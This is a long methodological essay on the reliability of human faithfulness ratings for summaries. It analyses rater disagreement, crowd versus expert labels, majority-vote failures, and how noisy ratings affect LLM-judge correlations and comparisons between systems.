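Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, ran this test on pairs of short sentences. They drew 100 pairs from each of five datasets and showed each pair to 50 crowd workers, who used a slider to rate how likely the second sentence was to be true if the first was true. After removing unreliable workers and unusable answers, the researchers had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. They adjusted the ratings for differences in how people use a slider.

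For each pair, they set aside ten ratings, fitted two statistical models to the rest, and checked which model better predicted the ten. One model assumed a single cluster of ratings, and the other could use several. One cluster was enough for most pairs. For 20%, a second cluster had more than a fifth of the weight, and the extra clusters usually improved the predictions. For one such pair, the rating depended on whether swatting something is necessarily forceful.

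This is strong evidence that some disagreement is not random. But two stable camps need not both be right. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski kept their instructions brief to study how people naturally draw inferences, so the camps may have differed partly because they followed different rules. That part of the disagreement would come from what Harvey and colleagues call ambiguity rather than impossibility, and better instructions could remove it.

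A single cluster of ratings doesn't prove that an item is clear either. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) distinguishes uncertainty about how to read a sentence from uncertainty about the state of the world. If everyone thinks a statement is about 60% likely, their slider ratings form one cluster, but they may split when they have to answer yes or no. The 20% therefore doesn't estimate how many items would divide raters in a yes/no task.

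Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also tested whether more context would reduce disagreement. They made new pairs by replacing one word in a Wikipedia sentence, and showed raters either the two words alone, the two sentences, or the whole paragraph with the altered sentence. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 with words to 0.41 with sentences and 0.56 with paragraphs. Longer texts are more tiring to read, which could explain some of the increase. But tiredness should mainly spread the ratings out, and the model with several clusters also had a larger advantage for sentences and paragraphs than for single words.

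Faithfulness raters work with much longer sources, so this result is a reason not to assume that showing them more text will make them agree. The study otherwise applies only loosely to faithfulness, because the sentences in its main experiment had at most 20 words and raters judged whether something was likely to be true, not whether a document supported it.

The usual three to five ratings per item are too few to repeat this test for faithfulness, because a 3–2 vote could easily come from either mistakes or a real division. Forty ratings per item would be enough. If each rater mislabeled 20% of clear sentences, at least 16 of the 40 raters would disagree with the majority on about 0.3% of clear sentences, compared with 85% of sentences that divide people evenly. A team could afford forty ratings each for a few dozen contested sentences, but not for a whole benchmark.

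### Rechecking contested labels

Seo and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence for faithfulness, because they examined labels for whether a document supports a statement. They had four language models judge 1,749 statements from 14 benchmarks. They then selected the 344 statements for which at least one model contradicted the human label and another model rated its reasoning complete, coherent and sound. Two of the researchers examined each of these statements and judged whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about it was debatable.

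| Result | Rule | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Both accepted the reasoning and saw nothing debatable | 117 |
| Model error | Both rejected the reasoning and saw nothing debatable | 68 |
| Ambiguous | All other cases | 159 |

Of the 276 statements with a questionable label, 42% had a wrong label and 58% were ambiguous, so by this count both explanations matter. But the result is partly circular, because a statement that two people disagree about counts as ambiguous unless a further review finds that one of them made a mistake. This definition cannot be used to test whether disagreement comes from ambiguity.

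In the first round, the two annotators agreed on only 52.4% of the statements. In 106 cases, one accepted the model's reasoning and the other rejected it, although neither saw anything debatable. These disagreements could be mistakes, or unclear cases in which each annotator noticed only one reading. Seo and colleagues reviewed them and revised some of the answers. Some of the statements they classed as ambiguous may also just be difficult. The largest category, with 38% of these statements, includes those that depend on indirect or subtle references in the document, and a subtle reference can still have one correct interpretation.

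According to the paper, the figures are not error rates for the original benchmarks. Before the test, a language model had already discarded about 42% of the examples as ambiguous or impossible to verify, and nobody checked the 1,405 statements that weren't selected. The annotators also read a model's argument before deciding, which may have swayed them toward its conclusion.

OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had no part in the selection, gave the same verdict on 85.3% of the clear statements but only 69.2% of the ambiguous ones, so they disagreed on 49 of the 159 ambiguous statements. According to the published acceptance rates, o1 accepted 136 of these statements and Claude accepted 89. If all these figures come from the same runs, o1 must have accepted the statement and Claude rejected it in 48 of the 49 disagreements. Random guessing would not produce such a one-sided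 split, but it would occur if o1 applied a looser rule than Claude. People may behave differently, but this suggests that a clearer definition of support could settle many of the cases.

### Estimating each rater's error rate

Chen and colleagues identified the weak raters they removed from TRIVIA+ with a statistical model that A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published in 1979. The model estimates the correct labels and the raters' error rates together, without reference labels. It can do this because a rater who often contradicts reliable raters is probably unreliable, and a label from reliable raters is probably correct.

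Suppose three raters label 100 sentences as supported or unsupported. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume both labels are equally common and each rater is equally likely to mislabel either kind of sentence. The full method instead estimates how common each label is and gives each rater a separate error rate for each correct label.

| Votes | Sentences |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 45 |
| A disagrees with B and C | 13 |
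| B disagrees with A and C | 21 |
| C disagrees with A and B | 21 |

1. Start by treating the majority label as correct.

2. Count each rater's errors against those labels. A has an error rate of 13%, and B and C have 21% each.

3. Use the error rates to calculate how likely each label is. When A stands alone, either A is right and the other two are both wrong, or the reverse. The odds in A's favor are (0.87/0.13) × (0.21/0.79)² = 0.47, which is a probability of 32%.

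4. Recalculate the error rates with these probabilities. Each of A's 13 lone votes now counts as 0.32 of a correct answer and 0.68 of an error. After the same adjustment for all the other sentences, A's error rate is 15%, and B's and C's are 26%.

5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing. They settle at 10% for A and 30% for B and C, and the probability that A is right when standing alone is now 62%.

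The method therefore overrules the majority on 13 sentences. It favors A because A agrees with B on 66 sentences and with C on 66, but B and C agree on only 58. Raters with high error rates often contradict each other, so B and C's agreement against A is weaker evidence than it looks.

This analysis assumes that each sentence has one correct label and that the raters' errors are independent given that label. The 55 split votes might instead come from unclear sentences on which all three raters gave reasonable answers. Because the votes and estimated error rates would be the same in either case, the method cannot determine whether the disagreements are mistakes. If they are, the estimates indicate which raters are mistaken more often.

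The second assumption can fail too. Suppose four of five raters accept every true statement that is missing from the source, and the fifth correctly rejects them. The model will tend to treat the four raters' answers as correct and estimate a high error rate for the fifth. If the team then drops its "worst" rater, it will lose the only one who followed the definition, and alpha will rise. Checking that rater on sentences with known answers would prevent this.

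### Disagreement that remains after the rules improve

Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* that if better rules can remove the disagreements caused by vague instructions, the remaining disagreements might reveal the truly unclear cases. They built seven datasets of 1,500 items each, on subjects such as billing categories, medical privacy and the relevance of images to text. Ten professional annotators first labeled about 50 items per dataset and asked questions, and the researchers revised the guidelines in response. Five annotators then independently labeled every item.

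Ke and colleagues conclude that the remaining disagreements are concentrated in boundary cases with no single right answer. Their main evidence is that the five annotators all chose different labels on only about 1% of items. They argue that if the guidelines were still unclear, the labels would diverge randomly much more often.

The rarity of complete disagreement is weak evidence against random mistakes. Three of the seven tasks have only two or three labels, so five annotators cannot all choose different ones. In the other four, random mistakes would also rarely make all five differ. If annotators on the 15-label task chose the right label 70% of the time and otherwise picked one of the other 14 at random, all five would differ on 1.9% of items, which is the figure the study reports for that task.

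How the votes split is better evidence, and the published figures for the two-label task on medical privacy are detailed enough to work this out. Votes were 3–2 on 19.9% of items. Another figure implies that 6.1% of all ratings matched no other rating of the same item. Each 4–1 vote contains one such rating out of five, so about 31% of items had a 4–1 vote. The table compares these votes with three hypothetical explanations that produce about the same amount of disagreement between pairs of raters.

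| | 5–0 | 4–1 | 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 49% | 31% | 20% |
| Raters mislabel 14% of all items at random | 47% | 39% | 15% |
| Raters toss coins on 48% of items and make no mistakes on the rest | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Raters mislabel 30% of the harder items (45% of the total) and 5% of the others | 50% | 29% | 21% |

If mistakes were spread evenly across items, a single rater would dissent more often than the data show, so Ke and colleagues are right that disagreement clusters on some items. But the last explanation fits the data well, and it assumes that every item has a correct answer. The clustering therefore shows that some items are harder than others, but not that they are unclear.

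The paper's example of a boundary case also suggests that the instructions were unclear. Three annotators classified a payment to a tea house as food and dining, and two classified it as culture and leisure. The guidelines put drinks in the first category and venues such as bars and card rooms in the second. One more sentence in the guidelines would settle where tea houses belong. A pilot of 50 items could easily have missed this gap. Without agreement figures from before the revision, nobody can tell how much disagreement the revision removed.

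None of the seven tasks concerns faithfulness, but data from Chen and colleagues suggest that groundedness raters also disagree mostly on harder items. They tested an LLM judge against their final labels and against versions with about 15% of the labels changed. The judge's accuracy fell from 74.9% with the final labels to 66.4% when the changes were random, but only to between 70.7% and 72.4% when the changed labels came from dissenting raters. These drops imply that the judge matched the final label on only about 58 to 64% of the disputed answers, so people and the judge tended to have trouble with the same answers. Those answers could be difficult or unclear, and some of their final labels could be wrong.

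A more direct test would have one group mark unclear sentences and a second group, who cannot see the marks, rate the same sentences for faithfulness. If most of the second group's disagreements fell on the marked sentences, unclear cases would be a good explanation for the low agreement. Koupaee and colleagues came close to this test when they removed ambiguous sentences, but they measured agreement between automatic judges and human labels, not among the human raters.

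## Do agreement and averaging lead to correct labels?

Raters who overlook the same errors will agree, and averaging their ratings won't reveal those errors. To find out how often this happens, researchers have to compare the group's labels with an outside standard, usually labels from experts, meaning people with more training or more time for each text. Crowd labels did fairly well in one such comparison and badly in others.

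### Adding crowd workers until the labels stop improving

In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) wanted to know how many crowd workers they needed to judge summaries of news articles. Two people from their lab labeled the 140 sentences of 50 machine-written summaries and merged their labels into a reference set. The researchers then collected 14 crowd labels for every sentence. Workers could label a sentence correct, incorrect or unclear, and the interface highlighted the source sentence that shared the most words with it.

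Falke and colleagues merged the crowd labels with MACE, a statistical model that estimates each worker's reliability and gives reliable workers more weight. They merged the labels of one to 14 workers and compared each result with the reference set. With three or more workers, Cohen's kappa was above 0.60, which Landis and Koch call substantial agreement. It reached 0.74 with nine workers and then leveled off. This is fairly good agreement, though Pagnoni and colleagues reached 0.86 against an expert with only three screened workers per sentence.

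Averaging should produce the rise up to nine workers, because individual slips cancel out. If slips were the only problem, kappa should keep climbing toward 1 as more workers join. It stopped well short of that, which could mean that the crowd missed a substantial share of the unfaithful sentences. If 10% of the sentences, or 14 of 140, were unfaithful, a kappa of 0.74 means that the crowd and the lab disagreed on six or seven sentences. If half of those were unfaithful sentences that the crowd accepted, it missed about three of the 14.

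The plateau doesn't show whether the crowd or the two people in the lab were wrong, though. If the crowd had labeled every sentence correctly and the people in the lab had made six or seven mistakes, the curve would have leveled off at the same height. The sample is also small enough that a single sentence moves kappa by about 0.04, so a slow improvement after the ninth worker could have gone unnoticed.

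Another experiment in the same study suggests that crowd labels depend partly on how the question is asked. Falke and colleagues took 373 pairs of summary sentences with the same content, where the crowd had labeled one sentence correct and the other incorrect. When crowd workers had to choose between the two, they preferred the sentence labeled incorrect in 16% of the pairs.

### Reliable averages that have nothing in common

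*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) collected ratings of 1,600 summaries, generated by 16 models from the same 100 news articles. Five Mechanical Turk workers and three experts rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency (the paper's word for faithfulness). Each expert had written research papers or a thesis on summarization. Both groups got the same instructions.

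Alpha was 0.49 for the crowd and 0.41 for the experts in their first round. Both groups fail Krippendorff's rule, but their average ratings are more reliable than individual ones. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the mean of five workers should have a reliability of about 0.83 and the mean of three experts about 0.68. On reliability alone, a researcher would choose the crowd.

Fabbri and colleagues then averaged each group's scores for every summary and correlated the two sets of averages. The correlation was close to 0. Random error lowers a correlation, but only by a predictable amount. If two averages measure the same quality and their errors are unrelated, the expected correlation between them is the square root of the product of their reliabilities:

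√(0.83 × 0.68) = 0.75

Noise therefore can't explain a correlation near 0. The averages of at least one group must mostly reflect something other than the quality the researchers asked about.

The paper gives one alpha per group for all its ratings, so the published alphas are not specific to faithfulness. But Narayanan's later analysis of the consistency scores alone found the same pattern of reliable averages and almost no correlation.

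The paper prints a few summaries with both groups' average scores. For consistency, they are as follows.

| Summary | Experts | Crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate account of a palace guard's fall | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| Accurate account of the fall that includes the words "camera camera camera" | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Account saying that the fall "was caught on a manhole cover" | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Reference summary of a football story, with a link to other news | 2.0 | 3.6 |
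| Reference summary of an incident with a US plane | 1.7 | 3.4 |

The crowd's scores average 3.5 both for the two summaries that the experts found fully consistent and for the other three. Fabbri and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate how the experts and the crowd differ, so they aren't a random sample.

Fabbri and colleagues also noticed that the crowd's scores were similar for all four qualities, and suggested that workers let their overall impression influence every score. This would explain why the summary with the repeated word has the lowest crowd score for consistency in the table, although its facts are right. It doesn't fully explain the low correlation with the experts' scores, because the workers' overall impression should still have been somewhat related to the experts' view of the same texts. A correlation this low could even come from a mix-up in matching the crowd's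 scores to the summaries, which would not show up in alpha either.

There are two reasons to trust the experts more than the crowd. First, four of the systems build their summaries by copying sentences from the article, so their output should be almost perfectly faithful. The experts gave these systems between 4.97 and 4.99 for consistency, while the lowest score for any system was 3.27. This check doesn't depend on a second group of raters. Second, in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had two language models rate the same summaries. The models' scores correlated with the experts' scores, but hardly at all with the crowd's. This evidence is weaker because models and experts can also share a mistake.

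The experts' final scores were not independent, however. In a second round, they could see their colleagues' scores while reviewing ratings that differed from a colleague's by more than two points. Alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71. Fabbri and colleagues encouraged the experts to stay critical but acknowledged that the procedure could pull scores toward the first-round average.

Zhang and colleagues, who searched Mechanical Turk for workers with high agreement, also found that different workers could give similar ratings without any sign that the ratings were correct. They repeated their task with eight workers from CloudResearch, a company that supplies screened raters. The two groups' median scores correlated significantly, but the second group matched the experts hardly better than the first, with a correlation of 0.08 and a similarly wide interval.

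Crowd averages sometimes agree with expert opinion. In Iskender and colleagues' study of German forum summaries, the average ratings of 24 workers correlated moderately to very strongly with two experts' ratings on nine qualities. These workers had passed a language test and a trial task that about a third of the candidates failed. But the summaries consisted of sentences copied from the forum, so they were unlikely to contain unsupported claims. Raters can also judge most of the nine qualities, such as grammar and focus, from the summary alone, but they may need to check the source to notice an unfaithful sentence.

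### A kappa of 0.85 and 25 missed summaries

For *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) chose material in which errors are hard to see. They collected 32 short stories by amateur writers on Reddit and had language models write three summaries of each. In one story, the narrator finds a date for Valentine's Day and keeps repeating, "Her heart was mine." At the end he kills the woman and eats her heart. One summary says he "dreams of finding love". The raters who checked the summary sentence by sentence missed this error, although anyone who has finished the story can see it once it is pointed out.

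Those raters were three freelancers from the website Upwork who had passed a pilot test. They labeled every sentence and gave a reason for each one they rejected. A summary counted as unfaithful if at least two of them flagged the same sentence. Fleiss' kappa for the sentence labels was 0.85, which meets Krippendorff's higher cut-off. The freelancers found 35 of the 96 summaries unfaithful.

Subbiah and colleagues also labeled the summaries in two other ways. Three of the researchers judged each summary as a whole and then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus, which took about ten hours. Three new freelancers decided whether each possible error on a list generated by GPT-4 was real, and then judged the summary. The researchers removed the false errors from this last set and merged everything that remained. After the merge, 60 of the 96 summaries counted as unfaithful.

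| Method | Fleiss' kappa | Unfaithful summaries found (of 60) | Faithful summaries flagged (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers, sentence by sentence | 0.85 | 35 | 0 |
| Authors, with discussion | 0.27 before discussion | 43 | 0 |
| Freelancers with GPT-4's list | 0.23 | 50 | 15 |

The group with by far the highest agreement found the fewest errors. The kappas are not fully comparable, because the first is for sentences and the others are for whole summaries, where one disputed sentence can change the verdict. Still, the authors agreed very little at first. All three gave the same label to only 46% of the summaries, compared with the 25% expected if they had tossed coins. The zeros in the last column mean little, because the final labels include everything that the first freelancers and the authors flagged.

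The kappa of 0.85 may also overstate how well the freelancers agreed on whether sentences were supported. In 21 of the 35 summaries they flagged as unfaithful, no sentence was flagged by all three. If there were 500 sentences in total, and each flagged summary had one flagged sentence that at least two freelancers had flagged, kappa for the choice between faithful and unfaithful would be about 0.74. The freelancers could also label a sentence as commentary, and easy agreement on that label might have raised the published figure.

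The choice of raters made an even larger difference. In a preliminary test, Subbiah and colleagues asked four people from Mechanical Turk and four from Upwork for a single verdict on each summary, and counted it as faithful if at least three of the four in a group accepted it. The Mechanical Turk workers found 97% of the summaries faithful, the Upwork workers 64% and the authors 45%. These percentages match the results for a subset of 33 summaries, of which only eight (24%) are faithful according to the final labels. At least three of the four Mechanical Turk workers must therefore have agreed to accept 32 of the 33, including at least 24 of the 25 unfaithful ones, so their consensus was wrong for most of the summaries.

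### Why a majority keeps the mistake

A majority vote corrects mistakes only if each rater is more likely to be right than wrong about the item. Most raters may well meet this condition on average but fail it for subtle errors. This can happen even if they don't influence one another, because the text can mislead each of them in the same way, as the Valentine's Day story does.

Suppose a sentence contains a hard error that each rater misses with a probability of 0.7, independently of the others. With three raters, the majority catches the error only if at least two of them notice it:

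3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

The majority label is therefore wrong 78% of the time, more often than a single rater's label. Adding raters makes it wrong even more often. The alternative is to flag a sentence as soon as one rater objects. The last column of the table shows how often this rule wrongly flags supported sentences if each rater does so 5% of the time.

| Raters | Majority misses the hard error | At least one rater catches it | At least one rater flags a supported sentence |
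|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 5% |
| 3 | 78% | 66% | 14% |
| 5 | 84% | 83% | 23% |
| 9 | 90% | 96% | 37% |

An average reflects the same error a little better than a vote does, because the minority's ratings still affect it. If raters who notice the error give the sentence a 2 out of 5 and the rest give it a 5, the mean approaches 4.1 as the number of raters grows. That score is very stable, and most readers would take it to mean the sentence is nearly faithful. With enough raters, a researcher can use the difference between 4.1 and 5 to detect the error. For example, flagging every sentence that at least three of 20 raters object to would catch 96% of such errors and wrongly flag about 8% of supported sentences. Hardly any study can afford 20 raters per sentence, though.

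Alpha does not detect the problem, and can even rise as errors become harder to find. In a hypothetical set of 100 sentences, 85 are faithful, five contain obvious errors and ten contain errors that are harder to find. Raters never flag a faithful sentence and always catch the obvious errors. The table shows what happens as the other ten errors become harder to find.

| Chance that a rater misses a hard error | Alpha between raters | Errors found by a majority of three (of 15) |
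|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.80 | 12.8 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 10.0 |
| 70% | 0.71 | 7.2 |
| 95% | 0.91 | 5.1 |

Alpha is highest in the last row, even though the labels there are the least accurate. Almost all the raters miss the hard errors, so they rarely disagree.

Nahum and colleagues measured how often unanimous crowd workers are wrong. Three Mechanical Turk workers judged each of 400 short texts from four benchmarks. Of the texts that all three called consistent with the source, 37.9% were inconsistent according to both the original labels and the researchers' corrected ones. Roughly 63% of all the texts in these benchmarks are inconsistent according to the original labels, so a unanimous vote carried some information, but far less than most people would expect. These workers lacked skill or patience, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.07 even after the researchers had rejected almost half of the submitted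 work, often because the explanations were meaningless or copied.

### Experts make mistakes too

All these comparisons treat expert labels, or labels that experts have corrected, as the truth. One could object that experts are also raters, who miss errors and can have low alphas of their own, and the evidence supports much of this objection. *STORYSUMM* used its own authors as experts, and they missed 17 of the 60 unfaithful summaries even after ten hours of work. The freelancers had caught 11 of those 17. In the study by Iskender and colleagues, two linguistics students served as the experts. Their kappa for the overall quality of summaries was 0.23 before they met to discuss their ratings and 0.64 afterward. For how informative the summaries were, it was slightly below 0 before the meetings.

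Nahum and colleagues had language models relabel 160 examples from each of four published benchmark datasets. Two of the researchers then rechecked every example on which the models and the original label differed, without seeing either label. They concluded that between 6% and 21% of the original labels were wrong. For three of the datasets, the original papers also report a chance-corrected measure of agreement.

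| Dataset | Material | Original agreement | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | BBC news summaries from Maynez and colleagues | kappa 0.70 | 16.9% |
| BEGIN | Answers in conversations | alpha 0.70 | 21.2% |
| VitaminC | Claims about Wikipedia passages | kappa 0.71 | 8.1% |

Agreement was practically the same in all three datasets, but BEGIN had more than twice as many wrong labels as VitaminC. Part of the reason is that people wrote VitaminC's claims to be true or false, so most of its labels don't come from raters, who reviewed only a sample. This favors building the correct answer into the data, as researchers do when they plant errors. The true error rates could be higher than those in the table, because nobody rechecked the examples on which the models agreed with the original label.

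The two authors who rechecked the labels disagreed fairly often, with a kappa of 0.49 on these difficult examples before discussion and 0.85 afterward. Of the labels they changed during discussion, 69% went from consistent to inconsistent, typically because one of them had found a problem that the other had overlooked. If they had simply been deferring to the more confident colleague, the changes would not obviously favor one direction. Pointing to a specific error does help win an argument, but it is also a good reason to change a label. Experts seem to overlook problems as other raters do, but less often.

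This weakens any claim about exactly how many errors a crowd misses. The strongest evidence against the crowd labels still holds, because it doesn't depend on the experts always being right. Anyone can read the story about the heart and check the summary. When an error comes with a quotation from the source and a reason, readers can judge it without trusting whoever found it.

### Merging errors from several methods

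If each method misses different errors, researchers can combine the methods' findings. The counts in *STORYSUMM* suggest this works well. The authors caught 24 of the 35 unfaithful summaries the freelancers had found (69%), and 19 of the 25 the freelancers had missed (76%). So the errors one group missed were no harder for the other group to catch, at least among the errors somebody found.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many unfaithful summaries are missing from the merged list. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The authors caught 69% of the freelancers' unfaithful summaries. If the 43 they found are also 69% of all unfaithful summaries, the total is about 63, and the merged list has 60. The true total could be higher, because errors that are hard for everyone to find would make the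 overlap misleadingly large.

The freelancers with GPT-4's list found six unfaithful summaries that the other two groups had missed. In one summary, a man who turns down the main character calls her a "Karen", but in the story it is his husband who calls her that.

But people also accepted errors from the list that weren't there. Of the 65 summaries they flagged with its help, the authors considered 15 faithful. In one story, Margaret curses the narrator's father and, through him, the narrator, Hope. One summary called Hope a victim of the curse, which GPT-4 marked as an error because the father was the target. The freelancers agreed with GPT-4, although Hope says in the story that Margaret cursed her "to this life".

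Other forms of help from language models gave mixed results in a small test on the 33 summaries mentioned above. Freelancers who judged whole summaries without help found 12 of the 25 unfaithful ones and flagged none of the eight faithful ones. A group that first read a critique written by Claude found nine and wrongly flagged three faithful ones. Another group, which read GPT-4's arguments for and against a single possible error, found 16 but also wrongly flagged three. The numbers are too small to rank these methods, but they show that raters can make mistakes by following a model.

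Carefully checked model suggestions can correct a large share of a benchmark's labels. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) reworked DeFacto, a dataset in which people had explained what was wrong with news summaries. The researchers first corrected the existing explanations. They then had a language model propose further errors, including doubtful ones, and decided which were real. The number of recorded errors rose 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131.

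Of the 500 summaries labeled consistent in DeFacto, 128 turned out to contain an error. According to the published totals, the researchers removed another 88 because they couldn't decide whether a suggested error was real. That left 284 of the original 500 labels. One person checked each example, except for 150 that two people labeled as a test, where raw agreement was 88%. Some of the 128 decisions could therefore be wrong.

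Merging biases labels toward "unfaithful", because adding errors can only turn faithful labels into unfaithful ones. If the researchers don't look equally hard for false alarms, the merged labels will be too strict. Peisakhovsky and colleagues did correct some false alarms, such as an earlier rater's objection to the words "the past decade", which the article supported. Subbiah and colleagues reviewed the errors from GPT-4's list, but accepted everything that the authors or a majority of the first freelancers had flagged.

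At least one of the accepted errors is debatable. In a story told from a dog's point of view, the dog believes his name is Tomorrow because a girl says the word so fondly. A summary calls him "a small terrier named Tomorrow", and only the authors flagged it. A reader could reasonably say that the summary follows the story's point of view. Unclear cases like this tend to be listed as errors when labels are merged, since one objection is enough. Researchers who merge labels should record the reason for every flag and have someone who didn't raise it look for the best defense of the sentence before counting it as unfaithful.

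## What unreliable ratings do to comparisons of systems and automatic judges

Researchers mostly collect faithfulness ratings to learn whether one system is more faithful than another, or whether an LLM judge can stand in for people. Random errors in the ratings make both comparisons less certain, and errors that raters share can reverse the result.

### The highest correlation a judge can reach

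If an automatic judge gave every summary the correct score, its scores would still correlate imperfectly with human ratings, because errors in the ratings weaken the correlation. Statisticians call this effect attenuation.

The formula follows from the earlier model, in which a rating is the item's true value plus an error. Errors that are unrelated to anything else leave the covariance of two sets of scores unchanged on average, but they add to the variance of each set. A correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so it shrinks. If R1 and R2 are the reliabilities of the two sets of scores,

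observed correlation = true correlation × √(R1 × R2)

If a single rating has a reliability of 0.30, the mean of three ratings has a reliability of 0.56. A perfect judge has a reliability of 1, so its expected correlation with that mean is √0.56, or 0.75. The table gives this ceiling for other cases.

| Reliability of one rating | One rater | Mean of 3 | Mean of 5 | Mean of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
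| 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

A correlation of 0.60 between a judge and the mean of three raters is close to the maximum possible, 0.65, if single ratings have a reliability of 0.20, but mediocre if their reliability is 0.67.

Attenuation also makes it harder to tell which of two judges is better. If their true correlations with faithfulness are 0.90 and 0.80, a ceiling of 0.75 reduces these to 0.68 and 0.60. The better judge should still have the higher correlation, but the gap is smaller, so researchers need more summaries to detect it.

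### Correcting for attenuation

Researchers can divide a judge's observed correlation with human ratings by the ceiling to estimate how well the judge would match the average of an unlimited number of similar raters. With a ceiling of 0.75, an observed correlation of 0.60 becomes 0.80. Because the corrected figure is an estimate, a paper that reports it should also report the uncorrected one.

The correction requires a good estimate of reliability for the same kind of items. In the Danish encyclopedia study, correcting the judge's correlation of 0.59 would give about 3.4, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1.

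More seriously, the correction fails when raters share errors. In the earlier example, the variances were 2 for true differences, 1 for shared errors and 7 for individual errors, and the ceiling for three raters again appears to be 0.75. One judge might measure true faithfulness perfectly, while a second matches it except that it also makes every error the raters share.

| Judge | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation |
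|---|---|---|
| Measures true faithfulness | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Makes the raters' shared errors | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The correction gives the flawed judge a perfect score and the perfect judge a lower one. It is justified only if researchers have some reason, such as a check against planted errors, to believe that the raters' agreement reflects faithfulness.

Narayanan provides a case in which the correction doesn't help. A language model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, scored the consistency of the 1,600 SummEval summaries. Its scores had a correlation of 0.605 with the experts' average and 0.025 with the crowd's. Both averages are reliable, with ceilings of 0.98 and 0.91, so the corrected correlations are 0.62 and 0.03. Across six model sizes, the correlation with the experts rose from 0.06 to about 0.6, while the correlation with the crowd never exceeded 0.053. A paper that reports a judge's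 "agreement with humans" therefore needs to specify who the raters were.

Narayanan suggests checking how much of the variance in scores depends on which system wrote the summary. For consistency, the share was 34% in the experts' averages and 1% in the crowd's. With 16 systems, chance alone would produce about 1%. The crowd's ratings are therefore useless for ranking these systems, although their reliability does not show this. The crowd's scores did differ from article to article, which would also fit a mix-up between systems in the data file. Narayanan does not settle on a cause.

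### Noise and leniency in a comparison of two systems

When people rate on a numerical scale, random errors make real differences between systems easier to miss, but they don't favor either system. Suppose two systems differ by 0.3 points and ratings of each system have a standard deviation of 1. With 100 independent ratings per system, a standard test has about a 56% chance of finding the difference significant. With 200, the chance is about 85%.

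For yes/no labels, random errors also shrink the difference itself. If raters miss a share m of unfaithful sentences and wrongly flag a share f of faithful ones, a system whose true rate of unfaithful sentences is p will appear to have a rate of

f + (1 − m − f) × p

Suppose raters miss 10% of unfaithful sentences and wrongly flag 10% of faithful ones. A system with 5% unfaithful sentences then appears to have 14%, and one with 15% appears to have 22%. The second system makes three times as many errors as the first but appears to make only about 1.6 times as many.

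Differences in rater leniency cancel out when every rater judges both systems. If three people judge system A and three others judge system B, those differences affect the gap between the systems' average scores. When raters' personal averages vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the gap between two equally good systems will have a standard deviation of 0.5 × √(1/3 + 1/3), or 0.41 points, even if each person rates a thousand summaries. Teams run this risk when they compare a new system's ratings with figures from an older paper that used different raters.

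### Many ratings from few people

Even when the same people judge both systems, some prefer one system's style. These preferences explain most of the 40% false-positive rate in Steen and Markert's simulation with three raters.

A short calculation shows how little preference this takes. Let ρ be the share of variance in the rated differences between two systems that comes from raters' lasting preferences, and let m be the number of documents each rater judges. The variance of the average difference is then larger than the test assumes by a factor of

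1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If ρ is only 4.5% and each rater judges 100 documents (m = 100), the factor is about 5.5. The standard error is then 2.3 times too small, and a test designed for a 5% false-positive rate has a rate of 40%. With 60 raters who judge five documents each, the factor falls to 1.18 and the false-positive rate to about 7%. Steen and Markert's simulation of that design gave about 8%. The rate reached the intended 5% only when every rater judged a single document and each document's ratings were averaged, a design that is rarely practical.

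Steen and Markert recommend two remedies. One is to fit a mixed-effects model, which estimates how much documents differ and how much raters differ in harshness and preferences, before testing the systems. The other is to assign raters to separate blocks of documents and average the ratings in each block, so that the averages are independent and a simple test works. Researchers have to plan the blocks in advance, because crowd workers won't form separate blocks if they can rate as many summaries as they like.

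Correct analysis doesn't make up for having too few raters. In the same simulations, the chance of detecting a real difference dropped sharply with only a few raters, even though the number of ratings stayed the same.

### Intervals for a metric's correlation

An automatic judge's correlation with human ratings is also estimated from a limited sample of documents and systems. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, used the bootstrap to calculate how uncertain such estimates are, and had to choose whether to resample the documents, the systems, or both.

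In one test of confidence intervals for a metric's correlation with human ratings, a dataset's systems and documents were randomly split into halves, and a 95% interval calculated from one half was checked against the correlation in the other. For system-level correlations with SummEval's relevance ratings, the interval contained that correlation 70% of the time when only the documents were resampled, 81% when only the systems were, and 98% when both were. An interval that ignores the choice of systems is therefore much too narrow for anyone who plans to use the metric on a new system.

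The appropriate intervals are very wide. ROUGE-2, an older metric that counts word pairs shared with a reference summary, had a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.84 for its system-level Kendall correlation on SummEval. Deutsch and colleagues calculated that the metric could therefore rank anywhere from 9% to 54% of system pairs in the wrong order. On an older dataset with 58 systems instead of 16, the interval was narrower, from 0.49 to 0.74.

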